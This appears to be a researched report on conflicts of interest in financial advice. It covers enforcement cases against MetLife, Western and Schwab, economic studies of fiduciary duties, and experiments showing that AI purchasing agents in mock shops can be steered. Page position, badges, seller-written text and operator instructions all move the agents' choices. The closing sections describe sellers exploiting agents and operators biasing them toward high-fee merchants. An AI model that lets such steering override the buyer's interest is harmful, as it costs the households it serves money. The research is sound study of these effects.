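In May 2016, FINRA fined MetLife Securities, the insurer's brokerage arm, $20 million and ordered it to pay customers another $5 million. It was FINRA's largest fine over variable annuities. Between 2009 and 2014, the firm approved 35,500 applications to replace one variable annuity with another. For each replacement, the broker had to complete a form comparing the costs and guarantees of the two contracts, as the law firm Orrick explains.

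FINRA examined a random sample of the transactions and found that 72% involved at least one material misstatement or omission about the customer's existing annuity. Some customers were told on the form that their old annuity cost more than the new one, when it cost less. Others were not told that they would lose a death benefit, a guaranteed income or a guaranteed interest rate.

The random selection is what makes the 72% informative. If FINRA had looked only at applications that led to complaints, a high error rate would have revealed little about the rest. From a random sample, it could estimate that about 25,600 of the 35,500 applications were flawed. FINRA's announcement doesn't give the size of the sample, but it needn't have been large. With 300 applications, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be:

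1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 300) ≈ 5 percentage points

The true rate would then probably lie between 67% and 77%, which is bad at either end.

Every error made the replacement look better than it was. Honest mistakes should sometimes have favored the old annuity, so the pattern suggests that commissions influenced the errors. The firm earned at least $152 million in commissions on these replacements, or about $4,300 per approved application. But FINRA alleged only negligence, so it didn't have to show that anyone meant to mislead.

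Supervisors approved 99.79% of the applications they received and turned down about 75 in six years. Given an error rate of 72%, this shows that the review stopped almost no faulty applications. A high approval rate alone would not show that, since careful brokers might submit only sound applications. FINRA found that the supervisors had not considered the relative costs and guarantees at all. Customers were unlikely to catch the errors later, because the quarterly statements for some contracts put total fees at $0.00. As at Prudential two decades earlier, the cost of the replacement did not appear where customers would look for it.

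### Western and the L Bonds

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Reg BI Enforcement Intensifies*, the SEC's first lawsuit under Regulation Best Interest was against Western International Securities, a brokerage in Pasadena, California, and five of its brokers. The case began with an examination by the SEC's Chicago office, as the SEC (2022) noted when it announced the charges that June.

Between July 2020 and April 2021, Western sold retail customers about $13.3 million of L Bonds, which GWG Holdings had issued to fund its operations. The bonds paid between 5.5% and 8.5% a year. They had no credit rating, and nobody expected a market to develop where customers could sell them early. GWG's prospectus described them as suitable only for people with "substantial financial resources" and no need to get at the money. GWG missed payments in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that April.

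The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) is based on what the brokers could have read before they sold the bonds, not on GWG's bankruptcy, which they couldn't have known about. GWG once made its money by buying life insurance policies from people who no longer wanted them, but by 2020 it had moved into lending against assets that are hard to sell. One broker allegedly believed GWG was still investing in life insurance when selling $250,000 of the bonds to a married couple. Western's chief compliance officer had a detailed outside report on the risks but did not give it to the brokers. Four of the five brokers had trained on an earlier issue of the bonds.

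The SEC also alleged that the bonds were wrong for at least seven particular customers. One was a 79-year-old retired truck driver with a moderate tolerance for risk and an income of $35,000, who invested $100,000. His broker wrote that the customer wanted more interest than the 0.05% his savings account paid. Many other investments also paid more than 0.05%, and the broker recorded no reason for choosing this one, which left Western with little defense.

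Western's supervisors checked that the forms were complete and that the purchase did not exceed 10% of the customer's net worth. The truck driver's purchase passed at exactly 10%, although it was a third of his readily available money. The limit was also easy to get around. Another customer reported a net worth of $250,000, then mentioned that he owned $800,000 in gold after his broker told him he would need a higher net worth to buy more. The broker did nothing to confirm this. Counting the gold reduced the customer's $100,000 purchase from 40% of his net worth to 9%.

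The case settled in July 2024. Western gave up $34,468, the commissions and fees it had kept from the five brokers' sales, and paid a $160,000 penalty, according to the SEC (2024). The brokers gave up their commissions and paid $12,500 each. Western had argued that the regulation was too vague to give fair notice of what it required, and The Texas Lawbook reports that the court refused the SEC's request to throw out this defense. The settlement left unresolved whether the regulation was too vague and how much research a broker owes a customer.

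### Nineteen accounts and a spreadsheet

In the same week, Western settled a second case with the SEC, this time over excessive trading. From July 2020 to July 2021, a Western broker named Christopher Kennedy day-traded options in 19 customer accounts. Several of the customers had little experience trading even shares, and most had told the firm they wanted moderate or low risk.

The accounts held about $700,000 each on average, and Kennedy bought more than $2 million of securities a month in each. That implies an annual turnover rate of about 34, when a rate of 6 is the usual marker of excessive trading. The SEC's order (2024) gives the range of turnover rates for the affected accounts as "6% and 108%", but by its own definition these must be multiples, so the busiest account turned over 108 times in a year. More than half of the accounts had cost-to-equity ratios above 20%. The customers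 paid about $1.27 million in total commissions.

Western knew most of this while it was happening. In March 2021, the chief compliance officer sent Kennedy and his supervisor a spreadsheet of 20 accounts with turnover rates of at least 4, commissions of at least 10% of equity, or both. Western then wrote to six customers to confirm that they understood the trading and its cost. None returned the letter within 30 days. Under Western's procedures, that should have stopped all trading in their accounts, but the trading continued. In late June, the supervisor reported that a 78-year-old widow had lost $525,000 in a month. In the last week of July, Western gave Kennedy more direct access to its trading systems on a trial basis, and he used it to place large, risky trades that lost his customers more money. The firm dismissed him in August for failing to cooperate with its internal investigation.

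In one attempt to fix the problem, Western's compliance officer asked for updated customer profiles that matched Kennedy's strategy. This made the evidence worse, because Kennedy either put false information into the forms himself or told customers what to write. The customers trusted him, so they signed. When a firm finds that trading doesn't match a customer's profile, it should first consider changing the trading.

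FINRA also brought a case against Western that week, over its supervision between 2016 and June 2020. InvestmentNews' *Finra fines broker-dealer $475k over churning supervision failures* (2024) reports warning signs in roughly 100 accounts, nine of which had paid more than $2.5 million in excessive trading costs. SteelEye (2024), which sells compliance software, adds that cost-to-equity ratios reached 55% and that Western had given supervisors no guidance on evaluating the ratio. Western later calculated the ratio but continued despite the results.

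Other firms reviewed only one day's trading at a time. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions July 2024* (2024) describes a firm whose entire system for detecting excessive trading was a supervisor reading brokers' daily order logs. FINRA (2016) fined Feltl & Company, a Minneapolis brokerage, $250,000, partly for a similar failure. Feltl's branch managers checked daily lists of trades in unit investment trusts, a type of fund with a fixed portfolio. The firm had access to a report that identified short-term trading, but it considered the report flawed and never passed it on. One broker's unsuitable trades cost customers nearly $65,000 in commissions.

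### Schwab's cash

A robo-adviser is an investment service that uses software to pick a portfolio from the client's answers to a questionnaire and rebalance it over time. No broker calls the client and nobody earns a commission on trades, so it might seem free of the conflicts in the other cases.

Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. The software kept part of every portfolio in cash. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, it told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns for the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries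 Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

With some invented numbers, suppose a client has $100,000 and the software keeps 10% in cash. The bank pays the client 0.1% on the $10,000 and lends it at 2.1%:

Schwab's income = $100,000 × 10% × (2.1% − 0.1%) = $200 a year

If the software had put the $10,000 into short-term government bonds paying 2%, the client would have earned $190 more. The account has no fee, but this costs the client about as much as a fee of 0.19% a year. If Schwab raises the cash setting from 10% to 15%, it earns $300 from this client, and its earnings from every other client with the same portfolio also rise by half.

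The conflict therefore comes from a single number that someone at the company chose. The software can then follow its instructions perfectly, and the harm is hard to detect from outside because no client gets noticeably worse advice than another. The operator of a purchasing agent could do the same by, for example, giving extra weight to delivery speed if the merchants that deliver fastest also pay the operator the highest fees.

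Regulators could see the conflict because Schwab had analyzed the effect of the cash allocation and kept the results. SEC examiners contributed to the investigation. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the allocation was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". In a statement excerpted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, Schwab said that the product's design helped clients through volatile markets and that the company had addressed the SEC's concerns years earlier.

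Cash steadies a portfolio, and some clients may have wanted it. The SEC's charges concerned what Schwab told clients, and the settlement did not forbid Schwab from holding cash in their portfolios or profiting from it. Schwab had to pay $187 million to harmed clients and hire a consultant to review its disclosures and marketing. An operator that described such a setting honestly would be much harder to charge on the same grounds, even if few customers read the description.

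### What FINRA found in 2025

FINRA publishes an annual report on the failures its staff have seen at brokerage firms. The consultancy ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* summarizes the latest, from December 2025. Firms fell short of Regulation Best Interest's care obligation by researching products too little, making recommendations that didn't fit the client's profile, and giving too little thought to cost and available alternatives. Many of their records for recommendations of account types and transfers of retirement savings were also weak or missing. InvestorCom's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report* also lists the handling of cost and alternatives as a common weakness, though InvestorCom sells products to help firms with such work.

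The SEC had alleged nearly all of these failures in its L Bond complaint three years earlier. Larger firms have also faced enforcement. In July 2024, Merrill Lynch agreed to pay customers $1,468,380 plus interest for failing to meet the regulation's compliance obligation (FINRA, 2024).

A topic can appear in FINRA's annual reports because many firms fail at it or because FINRA is worried about it, so the reports are not a survey. FINRA (2025) describes their contents as "noteworthy findings" from recent oversight, alongside good practices it wants other firms to copy. When the previous report came out in January 2025, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's head of member supervision, said its 24 topics reflected gaps FINRA had observed and areas of "emerging or increased risk", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Issues New Warning on Reg BI, Form CRS Compliance* (2025).

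### What the cases can't measure

Counts of enforcement actions are no better a measure of bad advice. FINRA was bringing about 1,500 actions a year when the law firm K&L Gates (2017) reviewed the previous year's largest cases, but most of what FINRA polices has little to do with recommendations. Its list for July 2016 names 27 firms under "Firms Fined", and FINRA found unsuitable trading at only one, Feltl. Many of the others had filed trade reports late or wrongly, kept poor records, or had weak controls against money laundering.

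A single large case can also distort total fines. In the first half of 2016, fines over variable annuities came to $20.7 million in seven cases, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *FINRA Reports VA Fines Down; Amounts Up*. MetLife's fine was $20 million, so the other six cases totaled $700,000. The total doesn't show that annuity sales got worse that year. FINRA had also announced in 2015 that its examiners would look at annuity exchanges, according to InvestmentNews' *MetLife penalty puts spotlight on bad variable annuity switches* (2016), and examiners mostly find problems in the areas they examine.

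Regulators also tend to bring the cases they can prove. A false comparison is easy to prove if the form and the old contract both survive. Excessive trading leaves a complete record of purchases and commissions, so anyone can calculate the ratios. Comparing the customer profile with the prospectus reveals a mismatch like the truck driver's. It is much harder to prove that a broker understood two reasonable funds, considered both, and chose the one that paid them more. That may be the most common kind of bad advice, but it would rarely appear in the enforcement record.

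Failures to advise are harder still to police. If an agent never mentions a better policy to a client with an overpriced one, the client signs no application and pays no new commission, so there is no transaction to examine. The enforcement record consists largely of cases in which advisers persuaded clients to do something, so it does not show that doing nothing is safe.

Even a strong case covers only part of a firm's business. Western sold $13.3 million of L Bonds with a minimum purchase of $25,000, so it could have made as many as 532 sales. The SEC described seven customers in detail, which was enough for a lawsuit but is little evidence of whether the bonds suited the rest. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions November 2025* (2025) points readers to a public database of all FINRA's formal actions, but the database would not include a problem that a firm quietly fixed after examiners raised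 it. MetLife's 72% is the only figure among these cases that measures how often something went wrong, and it applies to one kind of transaction at one firm.

### Are the penalties too small?

Critics often say that firms can treat penalties as a cost of doing business. Stradley Ronon's *As Regulation Best Interest Enforcement Cases Accelerate, It’s Time to Shift Strategy*, a law firm's note to its clients, called Western's penalty "relatively modest". This table compares penalties with what the firms earned. Disgorgement means giving up the profits from a violation.

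| Case | Firm's revenue from the conduct | Penalty | Disgorgement or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife, annuity replacements | At least $152 million | $20 million | Up to $5 million |
| Western, L Bonds | About $187,000 | $160,000 | $34,468 plus interest |
| Western, day trading | About $127,000, plus some fees | $140,000 | $9 million |
| Schwab, cash allocations | Not stated | $135 million | About $52 million, with interest |

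MetLife is the critics' best example. It paid the equivalent of about 16% of the $152 million in commissions it received from replacements. The comparison overstates how much MetLife kept, because the $152 million is revenue before expenses and includes commissions on the 28% of applications with no errors. But even if only 72% of the commissions came from flawed applications, that is about $109 million, more than four times what MetLife paid. The $5 million in compensation is harder to defend, because it comes to less than $200 for each of some 25,600 flawed applications.

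In the L Bond case, Western paid $196,468.63 including interest, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment of Defendant Western International Securities, Inc*. That is slightly more than it earned from the bonds, which would deter a firm that was certain to be caught. But if a firm expects regulators to catch one violation in four, the penalty must be more than four times its gain for the firm to expect to lose money by breaking the rule. We don't know the real chance of detection, for the reasons above, so we can't say exactly how large a penalty should be.

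The day-trading case shows why the penalty alone is a poor measure of enforcement. Western's $140,000 fine was tiny compared with the losses in Kennedy's accounts, but the firm also paid affected customers $9 million, about 70 times its own commissions. The SEC said it kept the fine low because Western had cooperated and had disclosed conduct that investigators hadn't yet found. Reducing fines for cooperation is sensible if it gets customers their money back, but it depends on firms believing that they would fare worse by not cooperating.

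Michael Kitces, a co-founder of a network for financial planners, estimated that Schwab's payment equaled all the revenue a robo-adviser would earn on $75 billion of assets, InvestmentNews reported. Clients had separately sued over what they said was as much as $500 million in missed gains, but a federal judge dismissed their class action because a statute barred the court from hearing it. The regulator's settlement was the more dependable way for those clients to get compensation.

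A fine that is negligible for one firm can also be large for another. InvestmentNews noted in 2016 that many independent brokerages had profit margins of only 1% or 2% and would struggle to survive a penalty like MetLife's. FINRA often reduces fines for small firms for this reason. It can also suspend individual brokers or bar them from the industry.

Western's history partly supports the critics. Its 2024 settlement with FINRA was its fifth with that regulator since 2019, according to Nicodemus (2024). But the trading in that case ran from 2016 to 2020, so some of it came before all five settlements and can't show that Western ignored them. The penalty came four to eight years after the conduct, and in that time a firm may change its managers, its owners or its whole business.

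## Did stricter duties improve the advice people received?

Enforcement cases show what particular firms did wrong, but not how good ordinary advice is or whether a stricter duty improves it. Economists have studied both questions. Two studies of American annuities found that a stricter duty helped, and the one that measured returns put the gain at a quarter of a percentage point a year, or $250 on a $100,000 investment. A Canadian study suggests the gain isn't larger partly because many advisers who recommend expensive funds believe in them and buy the same funds for themselves.

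### What advisers told mystery shoppers

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar had trained people visit American financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that benefited the adviser, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others gave the adviser less to gain, such as a portfolio of index funds, which copy a market index at very low cost. This let the researchers distinguish advisers who miss mistakes in general from those who miss only the mistakes that benefit them.

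The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often encouraged those that earned the advisers money. They also pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge higher fees, even when the client arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. The shoppers recorded only what advisers recommended, so the results don't show how many real clients would have followed the advice.

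In many such studies, the right advice is debatable. A European Commission exercise of about 1,200 mystery-shopping visits rated nearly 60% of the advice unsuitable, partly because it counted shares and mutual funds as too risky. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, reject that definition of unsuitable advice because economists generally think a diversified portfolio should include shares.

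In their own study of Indian life insurance agents, the right advice was clearer. Term insurance covers a fixed number of years and pays only if the customer dies in that time. Whole life insurance also builds savings, but in India a term policy plus a savings account could provide more than six times the value. Agents earned far more from whole life. At one bank that sold MetLife policies, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on policies with savings and 25% on term policies. Policies with savings also had much higher premiums for the same cover.

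The shoppers memorized scripts based on their own family circumstances, and the researchers didn't tell them what the study was testing. In about the first two dozen visits, every agent recommended a policy with savings. The researchers then had shoppers say they preferred to save in a bank. Even so, agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of the pilot visits.

In the main experiment, some shoppers said they wanted affordable cover for their families, which made term insurance the right product. Others said they lacked the discipline to save, which gave agents a plausible reason to recommend whole life. Separately, each shopper mentioned hearing that either term or whole life might be good. When shoppers needed term insurance, only 5% of agents recommended it alone, while 74% recommended whole life alone.

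Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the customer needed it, and 10 points more likely if the customer had heard it was good. They therefore gave what customers had heard about as much weight as customers' needs. They usually offered term insurance in addition to whole life, not as a replacement for it.

When shoppers wanted cheap cover and had heard good things about term insurance, agents who recommended it proposed 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 rupees a year. Agents who recommended whole life proposed less than a quarter as much cover, 522,000 rupees, for about 28,000 rupees a year. The shoppers reported that agents typically began by working out how much a customer could afford each month rather than how much cover the family needed.

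Some agents may have given bad advice out of ignorance. One described a whole life policy as term insurance, and another asked a shopper who wanted term insurance, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" But in the published version of the study, Anagol and colleagues report that agents seemed to aim for the highest premiums, and therefore the highest commissions.

They also tested two common remedies, disclosure and competition. From July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on policies linked to the stock market. Agents became much less likely to recommend those policies and instead recommended whole life, which paid them more and had no disclosure requirement. Competition worked a little better. Some shoppers needed term insurance but said they had heard that whole life was good. When they said they had heard this from a rival agent instead of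 a friend, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation, but no more likely to recommend it alone.

The study included 229 visits by five shoppers in Ahmedabad and 594 visits by four shoppers in Chennai, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organization. With so few shoppers, one person's manner could have affected the results, but the researchers could compare the same shopper using different scripts. Each agent sold for a single insurer, so their recommendations are a poor guide to what an independent adviser would say.

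### Advisers who break the rules again

Mystery shoppers can visit only a small fraction of advisers, but *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers every financial adviser registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. The data included about 1.2 million people and came from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public register, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

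In a 2016 version of the paper, Egan and colleagues found that prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. In total, about 72 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct either kept their jobs or found new ones in the industry within a year.

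Firms that hired advisers with misconduct records tended to pay less and to already employ more offenders. Misconduct was concentrated at firms with retail customers and in counties with elderly populations, low education and high incomes. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't know to check an adviser's record, while others use a clean record to attract customers who do.

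These figures leave out bad advice that no customer noticed, and they may include weak complaints that firms settled to avoid the cost of fighting them. We also can't tell from the records what would have happened under a stricter duty. But FINRA and its predecessor enforced a suitability rule throughout those years and published the offenders' names, and many offenders kept working.

### What changed under a stricter duty

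To measure the effect of a duty, researchers need to compare similar customers whose advisers work under different rules. Courts have imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers in some US states but not in others. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this difference to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which pay an income later instead of immediately. They compared advisers on either side of state borders, where customers are likely to be similar.

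The fiduciary duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities by 0.25 percentage points a year. On a $100,000 annuity that would otherwise earn 5% a year, the extra return adds up to about $3,900 over ten years. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms into the market by 16%.

A fall in the number of firms could be good or bad for customers, depending on which firms stay away. Some of the costs of a duty, such as paying a compliance lawyer, are the same whether a firm advises well or badly. Those costs drive out the least profitable firms, which might be the honest ones. But a duty also makes bad advice more expensive to give, because the customer can sue. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence of both effects. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

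The simulations are less certain than the measured gain, because they rely on a model to predict how firms would behave under laws no state has tried. States with a stricter duty may also differ in other ways, such as how easily a customer can bring a lawsuit. The returns cover only people who bought an annuity, so they can't show what happened to anyone who went without advice.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuity sales before and after the Labor Department's 2016 fiduciary rule. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities, and sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the department proposed its rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%.

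InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that these sales fell between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. The Labor Department proposed the rule in April 2015 and finalized it in April 2016, so brokers did not yet have to comply when sales fell. Firms apparently changed what they sold because they expected the stricter duty.

Other events, including a weak stock market, could have reduced sales that year. But sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, and a general loss of interest wouldn't easily explain why sales of expensive ones fell nearly three times as much. In an earlier version of the study, Egan and colleagues also report that insurers made cheaper annuities more widely available relative to expensive ones. They estimate that investors were better off as a result.

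That estimate depends on a model of what investors value. A 52% fall in sales does not mean that advice improved by 52%, since some customers may have bought another expensive product instead, as happened in India after the disclosure rule. The effect may not have lasted, because a court struck down the Labor Department's rule in 2018.

Both annuity studies found that a duty moved customers towards better products, but neither tested Regulation Best Interest. That rule is harder to study because brokers in every state had to start complying on the same day in June 2020, which left no neighboring state under the old rule for comparison. The pandemic was also changing how people saved and invested at the time.

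### The advisers who believed their own advice

These duties are mainly meant to stop advisers from putting their own interests first. But an adviser can also recommend a bad product because he thinks it is good. A client's account looks the same either way, so researchers need other evidence of what the adviser believes.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses trading records that two large Canadian firms provided for more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. The records include the personal accounts of most of the advisers. The advisers sold mutual funds from many companies, earned commissions, and owed their clients no fiduciary duty, so one would expect to find self-serving advice among them.

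The advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. The funds in their personal portfolios charged an average of 2.44% a year, slightly more than the 2.35% their clients paid. Both groups' risk-adjusted returns were about 3 percentage points a year lower than those of passive benchmarks, which follow the market.

In the longer 2018 version of the paper, some of whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that clients held only 1.5% of their money in passive funds and advisers held 1.2%. Advisers traded more than their clients in ordinary taxable accounts. Advisers were also a little more likely to buy funds that had just had a good year.

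Linnainmaa and colleagues tested whether clients with a taste for expensive funds had chosen advisers who shared it. They followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry, most of whom moved as a group to the same new adviser. Before the move, only about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with one by the future adviser. Afterwards the overlap more than quadrupled. The clients' tastes hadn't changed, so the new adviser was probably responsible for the increase.

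The evidence also suggests that the advisers did not buy bad funds as a sales tactic, so that they could tell clients they owned the same ones. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the period, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. Although they no longer had clients to persuade, they still bought actively managed funds that were about as expensive for their type as before, and they traded more often. Advisers who knew the funds were bad would have left the worst ones to their clients, but active advisers earned about 0.75 percentage points a year less than they would have by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

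Advisers' mistakes cost their clients money. Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by how well their personal portfolios performed, and found that clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the top tenth. Yet the advisers who bought expensive, poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers.

Five financial institutions gave Linnainmaa and colleagues data and C$55,000 in research support, and the industry has an obvious interest in a finding that its advisers are sincere. But the study also found that clients lost 3 percentage points a year, which is much less flattering, and its tests use trading records rather than advisers' statements about themselves. The study covers only two firms in one country, which is a better reason for caution. Linnainmaa and colleagues don't claim that conflicts of interest are harmless, and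 they cite many studies in which conflicts made advice worse.

A conflict of interest can also affect which advisers a firm hires. A firm paid by commission could hire people who sincerely prefer expensive funds, without ever asking anyone to mislead a client. The two Canadian firms apparently didn't do this, since they checked little more than whether an adviser had a license. But the operator of a purchasing agent could do it without noticing. If the operator tried several versions of the agent and kept the one that brought in the most revenue, that version might favor high-fee merchants, even though nobody had told the agent about the fees.

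### Loyalty and competence need separate tests

The Canadian results help readers judge the size of the measured gain from a fiduciary duty. The table also includes an estimate that the White House's Council of Economic Advisers made in 2015, while the Labor Department was preparing its rule.

| | Percentage points a year | Per year on 100,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a fiduciary duty, US deferred annuities | 0.25 | 250 |
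| Predicted gain from ending conflicted advice, US retirement accounts | 1 | 1,000 |
| Difference between clients of the best and worst tenths of advisers, Canada | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| Clients' shortfall against passive benchmarks, Canada | 3 | 3,000 |

The figures come from different products and countries, so subtracting one from another isn't valid. A fiduciary duty also doesn't remove every conflict of interest, which is one reason the measured gain is smaller than the council predicted. But if the Canadian advisers are at all typical, removing every conflict would still leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

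A good way to test an adviser's loyalty is to change what the adviser earns, keep the client the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. This is a better test than the popular question "Would you buy this yourself?", to which the Canadian advisers could truthfully have answered yes. Testing competence requires comparing the recommendation with what the client needed, whatever the adviser's motive.

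Suppose an adviser recommends a fund that charges 2.4% a year when an index fund holding similar shares charges 0.3%. If he would recommend the same fund without a commission, he passes the loyalty test, but a client with $100,000 invested still pays $2,100 a year more than necessary. The purchasing agent in the phone example would also pass if it picked the $85 contract whether or not the carrier paid a fee, even though the household would still have a bad signal.

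Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that fiduciary duties and commission bans don't address advisers' mistaken beliefs, because advisers would act the same way with their own money. This is true of commission bans, but the argument is too strong for rules that require care as well as loyalty, such as Regulation Best Interest. Before fees, the returns of the Canadian clients in the study were statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark, so most of their shortfall came from fees, which are easy to compare. Advisers who compared costs honestly would at least have seen the problem.

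A stricter duty might not have changed advisers' minds, though. An adviser who believes that good managers earn their fees can consider a fund's cost, conclude that the fund is worth it, and record a sincere reason. A regulator can call that advice incompetent only if it is willing to say that the belief is wrong. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest better education, screening or licensing of advisers, but warn that regulators would then have to define good advice, which could limit investors' choice. Tougher entry requirements could also make advice more expensive.

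### Do stricter rules leave people without advice?

Brokers and insurers have long argued that stricter duties hurt the customers they are meant to protect, because advice becomes more expensive to provide and firms stop serving people with small savings, leaving them without advice. The 16% fall in market entry by affected firms gives this argument some support. But the remaining firms may have taken on more customers, so the number of people getting advice did not necessarily fall by 16%.

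Commission also lets wealthier clients subsidize poorer ones. Suppose it costs an adviser £1,000 to advise a client properly. A 3% commission brings in £600 from someone investing £20,000 and £6,000 from someone investing £200,000. If clients must pay for advice directly, the wealthier client can look for an adviser who charges £1,000. The poorer client would have to pay the equivalent of 5% of their investment, and will probably decline.

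Britain banned commission on new investment advice in 2013. By then, several large banks had already closed or cut back their advice services for ordinary customers. A 2016 review by the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 32% of advice firms wanted clients to have at least £100,000 to invest, up from 13% in 2013, a shift that critics of the ban had predicted.

However, the share of adults receiving regulated financial advice later grew, from 6% in 2017 to about 8% in the year to 2020, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Part of the reason was probably a 2015 reform that gave people more freedom over their pension savings, and so more difficult decisions to make. Britain also raised the qualifications advisers needed when it introduced the ban, so the early losses can't be blamed on the ban alone, and the effects of the loyalty and competence rules are hard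 to separate.

Supporters of stricter rules reply that people lose little when they stop getting bad advice. An Indian family that bought no whole life policy could still buy term insurance and would be far better off. But the family might also buy nothing. Anagol and colleagues quote an American journalist who wrote in 1906, "Men do not insure of their own free will." The shoppers in their experiments had already decided to look for insurance, so the experiments couldn't measure how many people buy useful cover only because an agent persuades them.

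The value of bad advice therefore depends on what people would do without it. Suppose the market returns 6% a year and a poorly advised client earns 3%, as the Canadian shortfall would imply. If the client would otherwise have left the money in a bank account paying 2%, the advice leaves him 1 percentage point a year better off, though he takes more risk. If the account pays 4%, he would have earned more without the adviser. If he would have bought an index fund on his own, the advice costs him nearly 3 points a year.

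The British figures cover firms' minimums and how many people received advice, but not what people without advice did with their money. They therefore don't show whether the ban left those people worse off.

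## What do AI purchasing agents choose, and can they be steered?

Researchers can send an AI purchasing agent into the same mock shop thousands of times and change one detail on each visit, whereas a mystery shopper can visit an insurance agent only once or twice before the agent becomes suspicious. In these experiments, the AI agents usually prefer cheaper and better-rated products. But a product's place on the page, a badge, or a sentence written by the seller can affect their choices as much as a large difference in price, and an operator can steer many models with a simple instruction.

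An agent can fail in three ways. A loyal agent can make an error, picking the wrong product even though nobody is trying to influence its choice, like the agent in the phone example that overlooked the bad signal. A seller or marketplace can exploit the agent by changing what it sees to win a sale. The operator can steer its agent toward products that earn the operator money. A household could end up with the same bad phone contract in all three cases, so researchers can't identify the cause from the purchase alone. They have to vary one influence while holding the others constant.

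The experiments tested language models in simulated shops, not finished products such as Muse. Newer models have also replaced those used in the 2025 studies, though several 2026 studies show which findings still hold.

### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from staplers to washing machines. The agent looked at a screenshot of the page, explained its reasoning and put one product in the cart. It could not open other pages, so the experiment tests only how agents choose among the products shown.

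In the simplest tests, all eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, making it the right choice. When one listing was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in 9% of trials and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 64%. With a 10% discount, the failure rate fell to 1% for GPT-4.1 and about a third for Claude Sonnet 3.5. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some agents didn't notice the difference, and others dismissed it, for example as a display error. Because no seller or operator had tried to influence the choice, these were errors of competence rather than loyalty.

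To find out what else affected choices, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly attached three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a warning that only a few were left. Shuffling the positions ensured that a preference for the top row couldn't be explained by better products appearing there, as they tend to in real shops.

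They then estimated a conditional logit model, a standard way to infer a chooser's priorities from a large number of choices. The model gives each product *j* a score:

V(*j*) = position + tags + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + *d*(*j*)

The last term covers whatever else makes the product appealing, such as its brand. The probability of choosing the product depends on how its score compares with the scores of all eight:

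P(*j*) = exp V(*j*) ÷ [exp V(1) + exp V(2) + … + exp V(8)]

Adding to a product's score therefore multiplies its odds of being chosen. For GPT-4.1, the Overall Pick tag added 0.802 to the score, which multiplies the odds by exp(0.802), or about 2.23. A product that GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag raises the odds to 0.248, a probability of 19.9%. This table applies the same calculation to other changes.

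| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains an Overall Pick tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a Sponsored tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

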